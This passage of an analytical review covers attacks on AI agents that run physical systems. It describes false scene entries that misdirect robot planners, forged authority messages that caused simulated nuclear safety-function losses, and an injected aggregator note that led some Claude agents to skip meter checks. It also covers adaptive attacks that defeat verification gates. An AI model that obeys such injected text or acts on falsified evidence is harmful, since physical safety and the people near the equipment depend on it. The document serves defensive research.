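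Liu and colleagues had discarded attacks whose goals were impossible in the scene, so the remaining failures must come from faulty plans or from conditions the robot met while carrying them out. The false entries may have caused some of these failures. For example, if a false entry places a cup on the shelf when the cup is really on the table, the robot will reach for the shelf and find nothing.

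In the simulated kitchen that Nagaraja and colleagues studied, the simulator blocked an attempted action in only one run, so execution offered almost no protection. The difference from Liu's results probably comes from what each group counted. Nagaraja's group compared attempts at single actions, such as breaking a mug, with their results, and the model chose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. Liu's group compared a whole plan with the final state of the room.

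The gap between planning and execution is not a safety feature. The agents also failed at 30% to 75% of the users' own tasks, presumably for many of the same reasons, so a planner that improves at those tasks will probably improve at the attacker's too.

Failed attacks weren't always harmless. Liu and colleagues scored how much each attack changed the robot's sequence of actions. On VoxPoser with DeepSeek, one rival attack scored 14.30, against 9.95 for the false entries, although it achieved the attacker's goal less often. In a factory, a robot arm making unplanned movements could hurt someone even if it never reached the position the attacker intended.

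The group also tried the attack on a real humanoid robot. The user asked it to follow a set route once and return to the start. With a true description of the room it did so, but with false entries in the description it left the route partway and walked towards a computer. The planner received no camera images, and the researchers wrote the description by hand. The trial shows that a false description can misdirect a real robot, but not that an attacker could get one past the robot's own perception. It was a single demonstration, with no success rate.

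The simulations' rates also all assume that the attacker has already altered the description, and Liu and colleagues deliberately don't specify how. The telemetry tampering in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* is one possible route, though not necessarily an easy one. An attacker with that much access may also have simpler options. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) found that false range-sensor data changed a simulated robot's movement in all 30 runs of each of three tests, but noted that the same access would let an attacker drive the robot directly. An attacker might still prefer false data, because the logs would show a robot responding sensibly to an obstacle.

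### A nuclear control room run by language models

In the second study, *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026), attackers could send messages to language models running a simulated nuclear control room, but couldn't alter any measurements. A senior reactor operator has final command. Two more operators run the reactor and turbine sides of the plant, a field operator does low-impact jobs, and a safety adviser reviews decisions. One model plays every role in a given run, so the adviser reviews decisions made by the same model. Some tests left out the adviser, including 90 of the 149 sessions in the main comparison.

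The plant is a simple text-based simulation. It has 14 measurements, such as coolant flow and containment pressure, along with 11 subsystems and a list of alarms, and fixed rules update the measurements at each step. The simulator also tracks six critical safety functions:

- controlling the nuclear reaction
- removing heat from the core
- carrying that heat away from the reactor
- keeping the coolant system intact
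- keeping the containment building intact
- controlling radioactivity

Each function is intact, degraded or lost. If any function is lost, the attack succeeds and the session ends. An attack that only degrades a function counts as a failure. This test is stricter and more objective than asking another model whether a reply looks harmful.

Messages could arrive by four routes. An outsider could send a regulator's notice, a public inquiry or a work request. Someone posing as an insider could write as management or maintenance staff. A compromised supplier could send a vendor's advice or a draft change to a procedure. An auxiliary AI agent could produce output that the operators might consult. Some of these routes would exist in any plant that lets an agent read maintenance notes and supplier documents. Each attack could include up to ten messages, and after each one the attacker received a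 limited summary of its effect and could adapt the next.

Fixed rules limited what the operators could do. The rules classified every action by its type, the equipment involved and the condition of the plant. They forbade some actions, such as bypassing a safety system, and held high-impact ones until a simple program, standing in for a human supervisor, approved them. The rules were active in every test, so any loss of a safety function happened despite them.

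Approval may be a weaker safeguard in practice than in the program. In July 2025, the blogger veganmosfet showed in *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* that an office document could lead an AI assistant to write to a mock plant control system without asking, because the user had given it standing approval.

### Replayed attacks and fresh attacks

To compare models fairly, Lee and colleagues replayed 149 recorded attack sessions against each of four models, with the same messages in the same order. They also ran a larger test on two of the models, with about 574 sessions each, in which the attacking model wrote new messages for each target. The table gives the share of sessions in which the plant lost a safety function:

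| Model | Replayed attacks | Replayed sessions that defeated only this model | Fresh attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.4% (17) | 13 | 23.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% (13) | 7 | 37.5% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 12.1% (18) | 9 | Not tested |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 11.4% (17) | 8 | Not tested |

The fresh attacks seem to have done better mainly because they could respond to the target. A replayed message follows the original conversation, even if the new team has just said something different. Claude Haiku had the lowest loss rate in the replay but the higher rate of the two models tested with fresh attacks, so a buyer who looked only at the replay could misjudge it.

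The way sessions were selected probably also lowered the replay rates. Lee and colleagues kept only sessions with at least three attacker messages, but they report that almost all successful attacks succeeded within the first three. Because a session ends when a safety function is lost, this rule would have removed attacks that worked after one or two messages. The replay set also lacks one of the eight combinations of settings in the larger test, although that can't explain much of the difference. Both tests included sessions with and without optional guardrails, whose effect varied between models.

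Of the 149 replayed sessions, 50 (33.6%) defeated at least one model and none defeated all four. The counts for each model imply that 37 sessions defeated exactly one model, 11 defeated two and two defeated three. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models' vulnerabilities barely overlap.

Chance would produce much the same pattern, though. Suppose that each model lost sessions at random at its measured rate. The probability that a session defeats none of them is then

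(1 − 0.114) × (1 − 0.087) × (1 − 0.121) × (1 − 0.114) ≈ 0.63

so about 55 of the 149 sessions would defeat at least one model, slightly more than the 50 observed. The expected number defeating all four would be about 0.02. Finding none is therefore no surprise, and it isn't evidence that each model has its own distinctive weaknesses. Each model faced each session only once, so a real weakness looks the same as an unlucky run. Repeating the sessions would help to tell them apart.

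This matters for the researchers' proposed remedy, a panel of different models in which any member can veto an action. They calculate that the panel could have blocked all 50 successful attacks, but describe this as an upper bound. Vetoes can also be dangerous, because operators need to authorise emergency cooling during a coolant leak and a single mistaken or deceived model could prevent it.

With fresh attacks, impersonating someone in authority worked best, causing a loss in 37.8% of sessions on GPT-5.4-mini and 54.2% on Claude Haiku. Gradually building up to a harmful request came next, at 29.2% and 50.3%. Claims of authority were also the most successful notes on the sorting table, so this weakness doesn't seem to depend on whether the claim arrives through a camera or a message system. Lee and colleagues don't give overall rates for the four routes, so it is unclear whether a supposed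 maintenance worker is more persuasive than a vendor's document.

### How often the plant would fail without an attack

Lee and colleagues say they treat the operators' unprovoked mistakes separately from successful attacks, but they publish no rate for sessions without an attacker. This is a serious omission, because 94 of the 149 replayed sessions included a small coolant leak, which degrades one of the safety functions even when there is no attack. A team that handled the leak badly could lose the plant on its own.

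The leak itself doesn't seem to explain the losses. In the paper's breakdown of replay results for Gemma and Qwen, the two models together lost a safety function in 14 of 110 sessions that began with a healthy plant (12.7%) and in 21 of 188 that began with a leak (11.2%).

Some attacks mainly tried to extract hidden information, such as the operators' standing instructions. With fresh messages, these attacks still ended in the loss of a safety function in 9.0% of sessions on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.6% on Claude Haiku. The messages may have confused the operators, or the attacker may have used what it learned. But language models running this plant might lose a safety function about one time in ten even without an attack. In that case, most of the replay result could have little to do with the attacks, though the fresh attacks would still have had a considerable effect, especially on Claude Haiku.

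### From a text-only plant to a real one

Lee and colleagues describe their plant as an abstract simulator and say that the results concern the team's behaviour, not reactor physics, so these percentages don't measure the chance that an attacker could damage a real reactor. Each alarm in the simulated plant depends on a single measurement, whereas an operator in a real control room would often have several related readings that make a false story harder to believe. The study also gives language models a degree of control that CISA advises against.

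Another reason for caution is that all four models are small or low-cost versions, although the paper calls them frontier models. Liu and colleagues tested some newer models. A stronger model might be better at spotting a forged instruction, but it might also be better at carrying one out. Neither study compares small and large models from the same family.

The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute, whose staff co-wrote *NRT-Bench*, is also developing agents for reactor operation, so the subject is not purely hypothetical. *Pre-Execution Dual-Gate Verification and Dynamic Procedure Reconfiguration for LLM Agent System* (Kim, Baek and colleagues, 2026) proposes checks on such an agent before its actions take effect. A conference presentation by Cha describes agents that look up the relevant procedure, decide what to do and send commands to a reactor simulator. An attacker who could alter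 those procedures would have a route similar to the supplier route in *NRT-Bench*.

More detailed simulators are becoming available, at least for chemical plants. *OperAItor* (2026) models a reactor and a distillation column with eight automatic control loops, 22 alarms, backup pumps and 11 simulated safety functions that can intervene when the process becomes dangerous. It is designed to test how language models respond to equipment faults, not to attackers. Comparing sessions that include forged messages with sessions that have no messages, in a simulator like this, would show how many of the resulting mistakes the ordinary controls and safety systems can keep from causing harm.

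## A power-grid experiment with false telemetry and independent checks

The language models running the simulated nuclear plant received forged messages but accurate measurements. On an electricity grid, an attacker might falsify the measurements, and bad-data detection software might not catch it. An experiment from November 2026 tested what happens when an AI agent and its gate (an external check that must approve an action before it takes effect) both rely on falsified measurements.

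### Errors that agree with one another

Grid operators don't have a meter at every point. Their software combines the readings they do have with a model of the network to calculate the most likely voltages and power flows everywhere, which engineers call state estimation. There are usually more readings than the calculation needs, so the software can check them against one another. It works out what each meter should have read if the estimate were right, and raises an alarm when the actual readings differ too much:

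alarm if ‖z − h(x̂)‖ > τ

Here z is the list of readings, x̂ is the estimated state, h(x̂) is the list of readings that this state would produce, and τ is the alarm threshold.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that this check misses false readings that agree with one another and with the network model. Such readings fit the calculation as well as true readings would, so no discrepancy appears.

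Suppose two flow meters sit on the same pipe, with no branch between them, and the true flow is 100 litres a minute. If one reads 80 and the other reads 100, the mismatch shows something is wrong. If both read 80, they agree, just as they would if both were correct. A lower alarm threshold wouldn't help, because there is no discrepancy to detect. The operator needs evidence from outside the pair, such as how fast the pipe fills a tank.

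The largest grid that Liu's group simulated had 1,122 meters, and an attacker usually needed to control only ten of them to give one chosen quantity a specific false value. But the attacker also had to know the grid's configuration, which outsiders can't easily obtain, and alter the readings before the software used them. Spoofing a single sensor would usually create a mismatch with neighbouring sensors' readings. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, note that researchers commonly assume an attacker who knows everything about the system. They treat this as a useful worst case, since real attackers may know only part of it or nothing.

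This blind spot remains after 17 years of research. Li, Xiao and colleagues report in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (2026) that the standard tests still miss small errors that fit the physics, and that machine-learning detectors tend to treat such errors as noise. Their detector did better on simulated grids of 14 to 118 buses (the points where lines, generators and customers connect).

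Honest mistakes can go unnoticed in the same way. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) presents a checker that compares the claims of several cooperating grid agents with measurements and a physical model. In a simulated rural network, it reduced the time voltages spent outside their limits from an already low 0.07% to zero. The checker mostly missed messages that were out of date but internally consistent.

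### A gate that reads the same data as the agent

An ordinary gate for a grid agent calculates what a proposed action would do and blocks it if the result would be unsafe. *TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) tests a simple example. The gate blocked all 421 unsafe proposals from a random generator standing in for a deceived agent. However, the test used the same grid model as the gate to label proposals unsafe, so it shows only that the gate followed its own rules. The gate approved 5.63% of unsafe actions when the true loads differed from its figures by up to 20%, and 30.09% when the power lines could carry 20% less than the records stated.

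*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) studies an attacker who chooses errors to deceive the gate, whereas nobody had chosen the earlier errors for that purpose. (This is Qianxue Xia, not the Xia who wrote about digital twins.) The paper describes a shared-evidence failure, in which an agent and its gate rely on the same corrupted data. If both start from the same false voltage, the gate's approval shows only that it reached the same conclusion as the agent.

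Xia simulated a feeder, the part of a grid that carries power from a substation to customers, on a standard 123-bus test network. Some customers have solar panels or batteries. An aggregator, a company that manages many such units, asks permission for them to export more power. Exporting power raises the local voltage, which must not exceed 1.050 times its normal level.

The simulator hides the feeder's true state from the agent and the gate. They see only readings and network records, any of which may be false. If they approve a request, an evaluator applies the export to the true state and checks whether the voltage exceeds the limit.

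The test set had 1,654 cases, all with requests close to the limit. In some, an attacker had falsified the telemetry that the solar units and batteries sent through a cloud service. Others had errors in the utility's records, and the rest were clean.

The ordinary gate estimated the voltages from the telemetry, ran two tests for bad data, and predicted the voltages after the export. It approved the request if all the predicted voltages were within the limit. On clean data, it approved 3% of unsafe requests and rejected 3% of safe ones.

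With false telemetry, the agent approved 95% of the unsafe requests, 99% of which it would have rejected without the attack. The false data barely affected the bad-data tests. In one version of the attack, the main test's score typically rose by 0.9, while an alarm required a rise of about 30. The solar units' telemetry was almost the only evidence about voltage in their part of the feeder, so there was little other data to check it against.

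The 95% figure is for a capable attacker. Xia gave the attacker control over telemetry from the whole cloud service and the best of three versions of the attack for each request. When the attacker controlled only the telemetry of the aggregator making the request, the gate approved 39%.

### Checking the voltage with another meter

Xia's alternative, evidence-independent verification, starts after the ordinary gate has approved a request. It picks four smart meters, the kind that utilities install to bill customers, at the points where it expects the voltage to rise most. It then adds the predicted rise to each meter's reading:

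meter reading + predicted rise ≤ 1.050

Suppose, for illustration, that the true voltage at one point is 1.046 and the export will raise it by 0.007. The attacker has reduced the estimate to 1.040, so the ordinary gate calculates 1.040 + 0.007 = 1.047 and approves the export. The independent gate uses the smart meter's reading of 1.046, calculates 1.046 + 0.007 = 1.053 and rejects it. This check works without identifying whether the telemetry is false or who falsified it.

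If all four meters pass, the gate then releases part of the requested power and checks whether the voltage responds as the model predicted.

The table compares the main designs. The figures for unsafe requests are the shares that each gate approved, and the last column gives the share of safe requests that it rejected on clean data:

| Gate | Unsafe approved, false telemetry | Unsafe approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests rejected |
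|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the same telemetry, compared with the estimate | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used directly | 3.2% | 28% | 21% |
| Smart meters, used directly, plus a partial release | 3.1% | 12% | 22% |

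A larger safety margin is a poor defense against false telemetry. An attacker who knows the margin can choose false readings that just satisfy it, and a margin wide enough to stop most attacks also stopped every safe request. Taking a second reading from the telemetry system was no better, because the attacker could falsify that reading too.

The two ways of using the smart meters gave very different results. In the weaker one, the gate checked only whether the meters disagreed with the estimate by more than their normal error. In the illustration they differ by 0.006, about twice the typical meter error in the experiment, and a test designed to avoid false alarms could treat that as noise. The gate that used the readings directly checked whether the export would exceed the limit, and the same 0.006 difference was enough to change the result.

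Xia also tried feeding the four readings into the state estimation, as an engineer might. At settings meant to reject 10% of safe requests, this gate approved 31.9% of unsafe requests under attack, compared with 8.4% for the direct check. Because the estimation also used the false telemetry, adding the true readings typically removed only 16% of the error. In the illustration, that would move the estimate from 1.040 to about 1.041, and the request would still pass.

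Giving the solar units' telemetry much less weight in the software reduced unsafe approvals to 10.4%, statistically indistinguishable from the rate with the direct check. But the operator would have to know in advance which source to distrust. When only one aggregator's telemetry was false, reducing the weight beat the direct check by about eight percentage points, because there was more true data nearby to correct the estimate. The direct check therefore does not always make the best use of the readings, but it is much easier to audit because it needs only one addition and one comparison per meter.

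The 3.1% figure is uncertain because it comes from 147 unsafe requests, and Xia gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%. No request that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5% got through.

### What the independent check costs

Rejecting 22% of safe requests all day would be expensive. Most of the rejected requests were very close to the limit, where a small meter error can change the answer. Without the partial release, the gate rejected 56% of safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away. Every request in the experiment was within 1% of the limit, so a utility with a normal mix of requests would see fewer false rejections. Xia suggests using the check only for requests close to the limit.

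The operator can also choose how many meters to read. Reading one meter let through 19% of unsafe requests and rejected 11% of safe ones. Reading sixteen let through 0.2% but rejected 37%, because each extra reading is another chance for an error to cross the limit. More accurate meters would reduce both kinds of mistake. When Xia cut the meters' fixed error from 0.5% to 0.1%, the direct check's false rejections fell from 36% to 9%, and its unsafe approvals fell from 4.0% to 1.4%.

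The choice of meters also affects how many unsafe exports the gate approves. The gate picks the points with the largest predicted voltage rise. When Xia instead picked the points with the highest estimated voltage after the export, unsafe approvals increased from 3.2% to 15%, because the attacker could lower those estimates and make the gate pick the wrong meters.

### Mistakes in the utility's own records

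The independent gate did less well when the records were wrong but there had been no attack. Power lines usually carry electricity on three conductors, called phases, and a small customer often connects to only one. If the records list the wrong phase for a solar unit, the model adds its power to the wrong conductor and predicts the voltage rise in the wrong place. A smart meter can't fully correct this, because the gate uses the same records to identify the meter's phase and can therefore assign an accurate reading to the wrong one.

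With these errors, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests, and the full independent gate approved 12%. The partial release helped because it tested the model's prediction. It had not helped by itself against false telemetry, which gave the wrong starting voltage but did not affect how the voltage would respond. The full gate also rejected 30% of safe requests in these cases. Xia counts these rejections as correct referrals to a person, which seems fair because the model was wrong.

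Other record errors were easier to handle. The independent gate reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when the records listed the wrong electrical properties for a line, and from 12% to 3% when they listed a voltage-control function as on but it was off. When the records listed the wrong position for a switch, the bad-data tests stopped every request, safe or unsafe, so the aggregator could export nothing more until somebody corrected the record.

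Such mistakes are common in practice. Li, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Imperfect Signals to Trustworthy Structure*, worked with the Texas utility Oncor on three feeders with more than 8,000 meters. The utility's initial records of connections and phases were about 80% accurate. Some linked a customer's meter to a transformer miles away or across a river. Crews doing storm repairs and new construction change the network faster than staff update the records, and human error adds more mistakes. Xia's percentages are for cases in which the relevant record is already wrong, so they don't show how often a utility would approve an unsafe request overall.

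### Attacks designed for the new gate

Xia designed the false telemetry in the main test to fool the ordinary gate. Xia then tried adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they must pass. The attacker knew how each gate worked, its settings and which meters it would read, but could not see or change those readings. For each request, the attacker picked the most promising of 18 candidate attacks. Xia developed the method on existing cases, then ran it without further changes on 300 new ones, 143 of which had unsafe requests.

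The independent gate approved 87% of the unsafe requests. It took its starting voltage from the smart meters but predicted the voltage rise from the solar units' reported output, which the attacker controlled. False reports made the predicted rise too small. In the earlier illustration, a predicted rise of 0.003 instead of 0.007 would give 1.046 + 0.003 = 1.049, and the gate would approve an export that took the true voltage to 1.053. The partial release didn't expose the error. The two gates that fed meter readings into the state estimation each approved 98% of the unsafe requests.

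Xia repaired the gate by calculating the rise from the operator's commands to the units instead of the units' reports. On clean cases, this changed the predicted rise by at most 0.004%. The repair blocked this route, but the best remaining attacks still got 20% of unsafe requests through. False telemetry could still slightly distort the feeder model's calculations, and near the limit a slight distortion can be enough to let an unsafe request through.

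On the same new cases, the repaired gate approved 11% of unsafe requests under the attack designed for the ordinary gate, so designing an attack for the repaired gate added nine percentage points to reach 20%. Even 11% is well above the 3.1% in the main test. The new cases may have been harder, or the gate's settings may have been more lenient to avoid rejecting so many safe requests. Either way, 3.1% is too low as a general estimate of the share of unsafe requests the gate approves.

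Most of the unsafe requests that got through did limited harm. In the targeted attacks, the repaired gate let through only 1.7% of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, compared with 43% for the gate that simply added meter readings to the estimation. Even an attacker who could see the meter readings and choose the best candidate would have got 23% of all unsafe requests past the repaired gate.

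Still, a cleverer attacker might exceed 20%, because the search covered only a fixed set of attacks. Xia had expected at least 90% of them to change the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range. The original design had also left open the route behind the 87%, which Xia found only by deliberately attacking the gate, and another researcher could find a further route.

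### Three Claude models as the operator

The gate tests used fixed requests and no language model. To find out whether agents would make the same mistake, Xia gave Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tools for estimating the feeder's state, predicting the effect of an export, reading smart meters and making a partial release. Each tool's output included the source of its data. The agent could approve a request, approve part of it, reject it or refer it to a person.

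Xia expected the agents to fail as the ordinary gate had, because they had the same estimate and the same model. A simple script that trusted both served as a comparison. With no gate in place, these are the numbers of unsafe requests that ended with the voltage above the limit:

| Decision-maker | False telemetry (two attacks) | False telemetry with an added note | Wrong phase records |
|---|---|---|---|
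| Script that trusts the estimate | 58 of 58 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 58 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 |

Contrary to expectation, false telemetry alone led to no violations. The agents checked the smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. When the meters near the solar units read higher than the estimate, the agents reduced the export, rejected it or passed it to a person.

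This is one of the more encouraging results for agents facing false evidence, but the set-up helped them. The agents had one tool for listing independent meters and another for reading them, and the data labels clearly distinguished the sources. An agent with a single stream of readings would have had nothing to compare it with. The agents were also cautious on clean data, where they allowed only 68% to 76% of the power in safe requests, compared with 96% for the trusting script with the independent gate.

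The added note was an indirect prompt injection, written as if it came from the aggregator, that said the agent did not need to verify the request. With the note present, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the solar units and none where the model predicted the largest rise.

Xia's conclusion that one sentence switched off the check for two of the three models makes the effect sound more general than it was. With the note present, Haiku and Sonnet each handled at least 27 of the 29 unsafe requests correctly, and Sonnet did check, though in the wrong places. Three new violations and no improvements would also give p = 0.25 on the exact test that Xia uses for other comparisons, so the totals alone can't rule out chance. But Haiku didn't read any meters in its two cases, which suggests that the note mattered.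 The note is also a very simple injection, and in the experiments with logs, plausible explanations often worked better than plain orders.

Wrong phase records caused five violations without any attacker. Xia tried adding the rules for independent checking to the agents' instructions. With wrong records, Haiku's violations fell from four to one, but Sonnet's rose from one to four and Opus's from none to two. Each of these changes could be due to chance. The written rules were cruder than the gate's statistical tests, and a script that followed them exactly allowed six violations in 23. The rules may even have made the agents' judgement worse, though these numbers are too small to establish this.

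Xia then applied the independent gate to the decisions the agents had made without it. The gate would have prevented seven of the eight violations in the table and caused no new ones. The eighth was a partial approval with wrong phase records.

### A choice to check and a duty to check

In a further study, Haiku and Sonnet could call the independent gate themselves as a tool. Using it was optional in one version, while in the other the system carried out an approval only if the tool had verified that exact export. The false telemetry came with the injected note.

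When the tool was optional, Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Making it compulsory did not reduce violations:

| Decision-maker | Violations, optional tool | Violations, compulsory tool |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |
| Script that always submits verified exports | 11 of 164 | 11 of 164 |
| Script that never calls the tool | 72 of 164 | 0 of 164 |

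Nearly all the agents' violations came from exports that the tool had wrongly verified, mostly because of wrong phase records. Requiring an agent to use a checker can't correct the checker's mistakes, but it can prevent violations by an agent that would otherwise skip the check. In the last row, a decision-maker that never checked caused 72 violations when checking was optional and none when it was required, though it also exported nothing when checking was required.

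A utility can't be sure that its agent will behave like Haiku or Sonnet and not like that script, particularly after a change of model or a more persuasive note. Compulsion lowered safely exported power by five percentage points for Haiku and two for Sonnet, and neither change was statistically significant. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for removing the choice.

The partial release itself carries a small risk because it changes the real voltage. In the earlier study, the agents made partial releases in 1,027 episodes, and in seven of those the releases pushed the voltage over the limit, by at most 0.07%. A similar test on a chemical reactor could be more dangerous than on a feeder.

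### Are the meters really independent?

The defence works only if the attacker doesn't control the smart meters. That is plausible for the attack Xia studied. *Procedural Generation of Communication Networks in Power Systems* (2024) describes smart-meter data as usually travelling separately from a utility's traditional control system, so a breach of the solar units' cloud service wouldn't necessarily reach the meter data. But according to the same paper, one exploit can affect every smart meter of a given type. An attacker who controlled both the cloud service and the meters could make the meter in the illustration also read 1.040, and the independent gate would approve the export.

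Two sources may also share a dependency less obvious than a network. The phase records made the meters partly dependent on the model they were supposed to check. A supplier's update could introduce the same error into two kinds of sensor, as could a technician who calibrates both against the same faulty instrument. Xia concludes that every input to a safety decision, including the gate's own inputs, needs a check on its provenance.

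Many utilities might struggle to do this. They already use AI to set maintenance priorities and forecast demand, but *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert as saying that "most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system read", or what it then did and why. A utility in that position couldn't tell whether its agent and its gate had used the same source.

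The readings must also arrive in time. Xia's simulated meters return readings without delay. According to *Economic Impact Assessment of Denial-of-Service and Time-Delay Attacks on Advanced Metering Infrastructure* (2026), real meters commonly record consumption every 15 minutes to an hour, and utilities may collect the data only several times a day. Xia acknowledges that even a reading on demand takes minutes. Passing clouds can change solar output in that time, so a true reading may be out of date when the gate uses it. An attacker who could only delay the meters' messages might therefore weaken the check without falsifying anything.

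### One feeder and one researcher

Xia, the paper's only author, designed the attacks, the gate, the agents' tools and the scoring. This isn't a reason to distrust the results, several of which went against Xia's own predictions, but it limits how hard the defence has been tested, because the person who built the gate also designed the adaptive attacker.

The feeder is a standard test network, not a copy of a real one. All the requests near the limit came from beyond a single voltage regulator, in an area with half the feeder's solar capacity. The simulation used separate snapshots, so it couldn't show an attacker building up a false picture over hours or an operator noticing an odd trend. A different feeder might have more instruments near its solar units, which would make false telemetry easier to detect, or too few smart meters for a useful independent check.

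The agent results are less certain than the gate results. The first study had 1,500 episodes but only 150 different physical cases, and the same 29 unsafe requests appeared in every test with false telemetry. The agents committed no violations in 174 decisions under false telemetry alone, and Xia gives an upper limit of 2.1% on the true violation rate. Counting those decisions as only 29 independent tests, one per request, would raise that limit to about 12%. All three models also came from one company, and the attackers didn't adapt to the agents' habit of reading meters. An attacker who knew which meters an agent preferred could try to keep the false estimate close to the true values at those meters.

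The 1,500 episodes cost $61, so larger samples would not be expensive. Other researchers could repeat the work on Stormbreaker, a testbed for language-model agents in power systems that the U.S. Department of Energy announced in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). It lets users change one component at a time, such as the tools or the instructions, and make a scenario harder until the model fails. Removing the independent meters from an agent's tools, or the labels that give each reading's source, would show how much of the Claude models' caution came from the tools Xia gave them rather than from the models themselves.

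## Spoofing incidents in operating systems

Xia's feeder existed only in software, but attackers have also falsified data in working plants, and false satellite signals have reached ships at sea. These incidents deceived people and conventional automation, not language-model agents, but an agent that relied on the same systems would have received the same false data.

### Stuxnet and the recorded pressures

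Stuxnet was malicious software designed to damage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge spins uranium gas in a fast, fragile rotor, which can break if the gas pressure or rotor speed is wrong. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) analyzes both the code and the plant, and describes two separate attacks, only one of which replayed old sensor readings.

Stuxnet's earlier attack raised the gas pressure in the centrifuges. The malware placed itself inside the controllers that protected them, between the sensors and the normal program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop while the real pressure rose. The normal program kept running on the recorded values, but its commands no longer had any effect. The control-room screens and any automatic alarms received the same recording.

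The operators, the alarms and the control program therefore all depended on one false source, as the agent and the ordinary gate did in Xia's experiment. Neither another alarm connected to the same controller nor an agent reading the plant's data server would have helped. A separately connected gauge might have helped, but only if the attackers could not change its calibration. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet changed the calibration of the plant's pressure sensors so that other devices treated any pressure as normal.

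Langner found that the replay did not hide the second attack, which began in 2009 and changed the speed of the rotors, although many accounts say it did. The second attack suspended the controller's normal program, so the speeds in its memory stopped updating and any monitoring software would have kept showing the last values. Rotor speed is normally constant, so a frozen value looked right. Langner suggests that staff could have heard the rotors slow down and speed up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

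Somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. In 2010 a Belarusian company, VirusBlokAda, found a later version that spread better and was much easier to notice. This version still contained the unused code for the pressure attack. Without that code, Langner thinks, the earlier version might never have been identified.

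The code is strong evidence of what the attackers intended but not of what they achieved. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's problems in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem that directly affected at least 11 groups of centrifuges between November 2009 and late January 2010. That timing fits the second attack, but this type of centrifuge broke often anyway. Officials close to the UN's nuclear inspectors put the rate at up to 10% a year. Langner hints at American involvement, though the code doesn't identify its makers.

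### Altered controllers at US utilities

The most recent government evidence is a warning from the FBI and its partner agencies, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), published in April and updated in July. Since at least March 2026, attackers have disrupted controllers left reachable from the internet at organisations in sectors including local government, water and energy.

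The attackers copied each controller's project file, which contains its program and settings. They then changed or deleted parts of the program and altered the data on operators' screens. Some changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so equipment could enter an unsafe condition without alerting the operators. At one site, the altered program kept the controller's ordinary functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits.

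Missing alarms are a kind of false evidence that the laboratory experiments largely ignored. An agent that checks a list of alarms will probably take an empty list to mean the plant is healthy, and no filter can find anything suspicious in an empty list. The agent would need to compare the list with the measurements, which could also be false.

The FBI and its partners identified the disruption through their work with victims. They advise owners to compare the program running on each controller with a known good copy, and to check backups for the attackers' changes before restoring them. The comparison could reveal an altered program even if every value on the screens looked normal, but it wouldn't reveal a false signal from a sensor.

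Seven agencies attribute the attacks to a group affiliated with Iran and published network addresses that the attackers used, but the public can't check the attribution from those addresses alone. The agencies' warning reports that a few victims suffered operational disruption and financial loss. It doesn't name the victims, describe what the altered screens showed or explain how long the operators believed them.

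Langner argued in 2013 that attacks like Stuxnet would not require a state's resources. The 2026 campaign partly supports his claim, because the attackers used the manufacturers' own programming software to reach poorly protected devices. However, the agencies believe this group has a state's backing. An earlier group, which they link to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, compromised at least 75 devices in a similar campaign that began in November 2023.

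### False positions at sea and in the air

Far more spoofing incidents have involved satellite navigation than industrial plants. The Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation (RNTF) campaigns for backups to satellite navigation. Its *GNSS Interference in Maritime* presents a report by the Royal Institute of Navigation and distinguishes spoofing from jamming, which drowns out the satellite signals so that a receiver can't calculate a position at all.

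When jamming leaves an agent without a position, software can easily detect the loss, and a designer can decide in advance what the agent should do. Spoofing gives the agent a false position, and there may be no sign that anything is wrong. News reports often confuse the two, so a headline about jamming may describe a ship whose reported position was wrong.

Large ships broadcast their identity, position and speed over a system called AIS. The position usually comes from the ship's satellite navigation receiver, so researchers can use these broadcasts to study spoofing at sea. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on a Georgia Tech analysis of the broadcasts, which found 31 areas with persistently abnormal positions and strong evidence of large-area spoofing in at least 22 of them.

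The signs of spoofing included movements that no ship could make. Such signs readily reveal crude interference, but a false track that a real ship could have sailed, as in the 2013 yacht trial, would be much harder to detect. The count of 22 areas is therefore better evidence of how widespread obvious spoofing is than of how often spoofing deceives crews.

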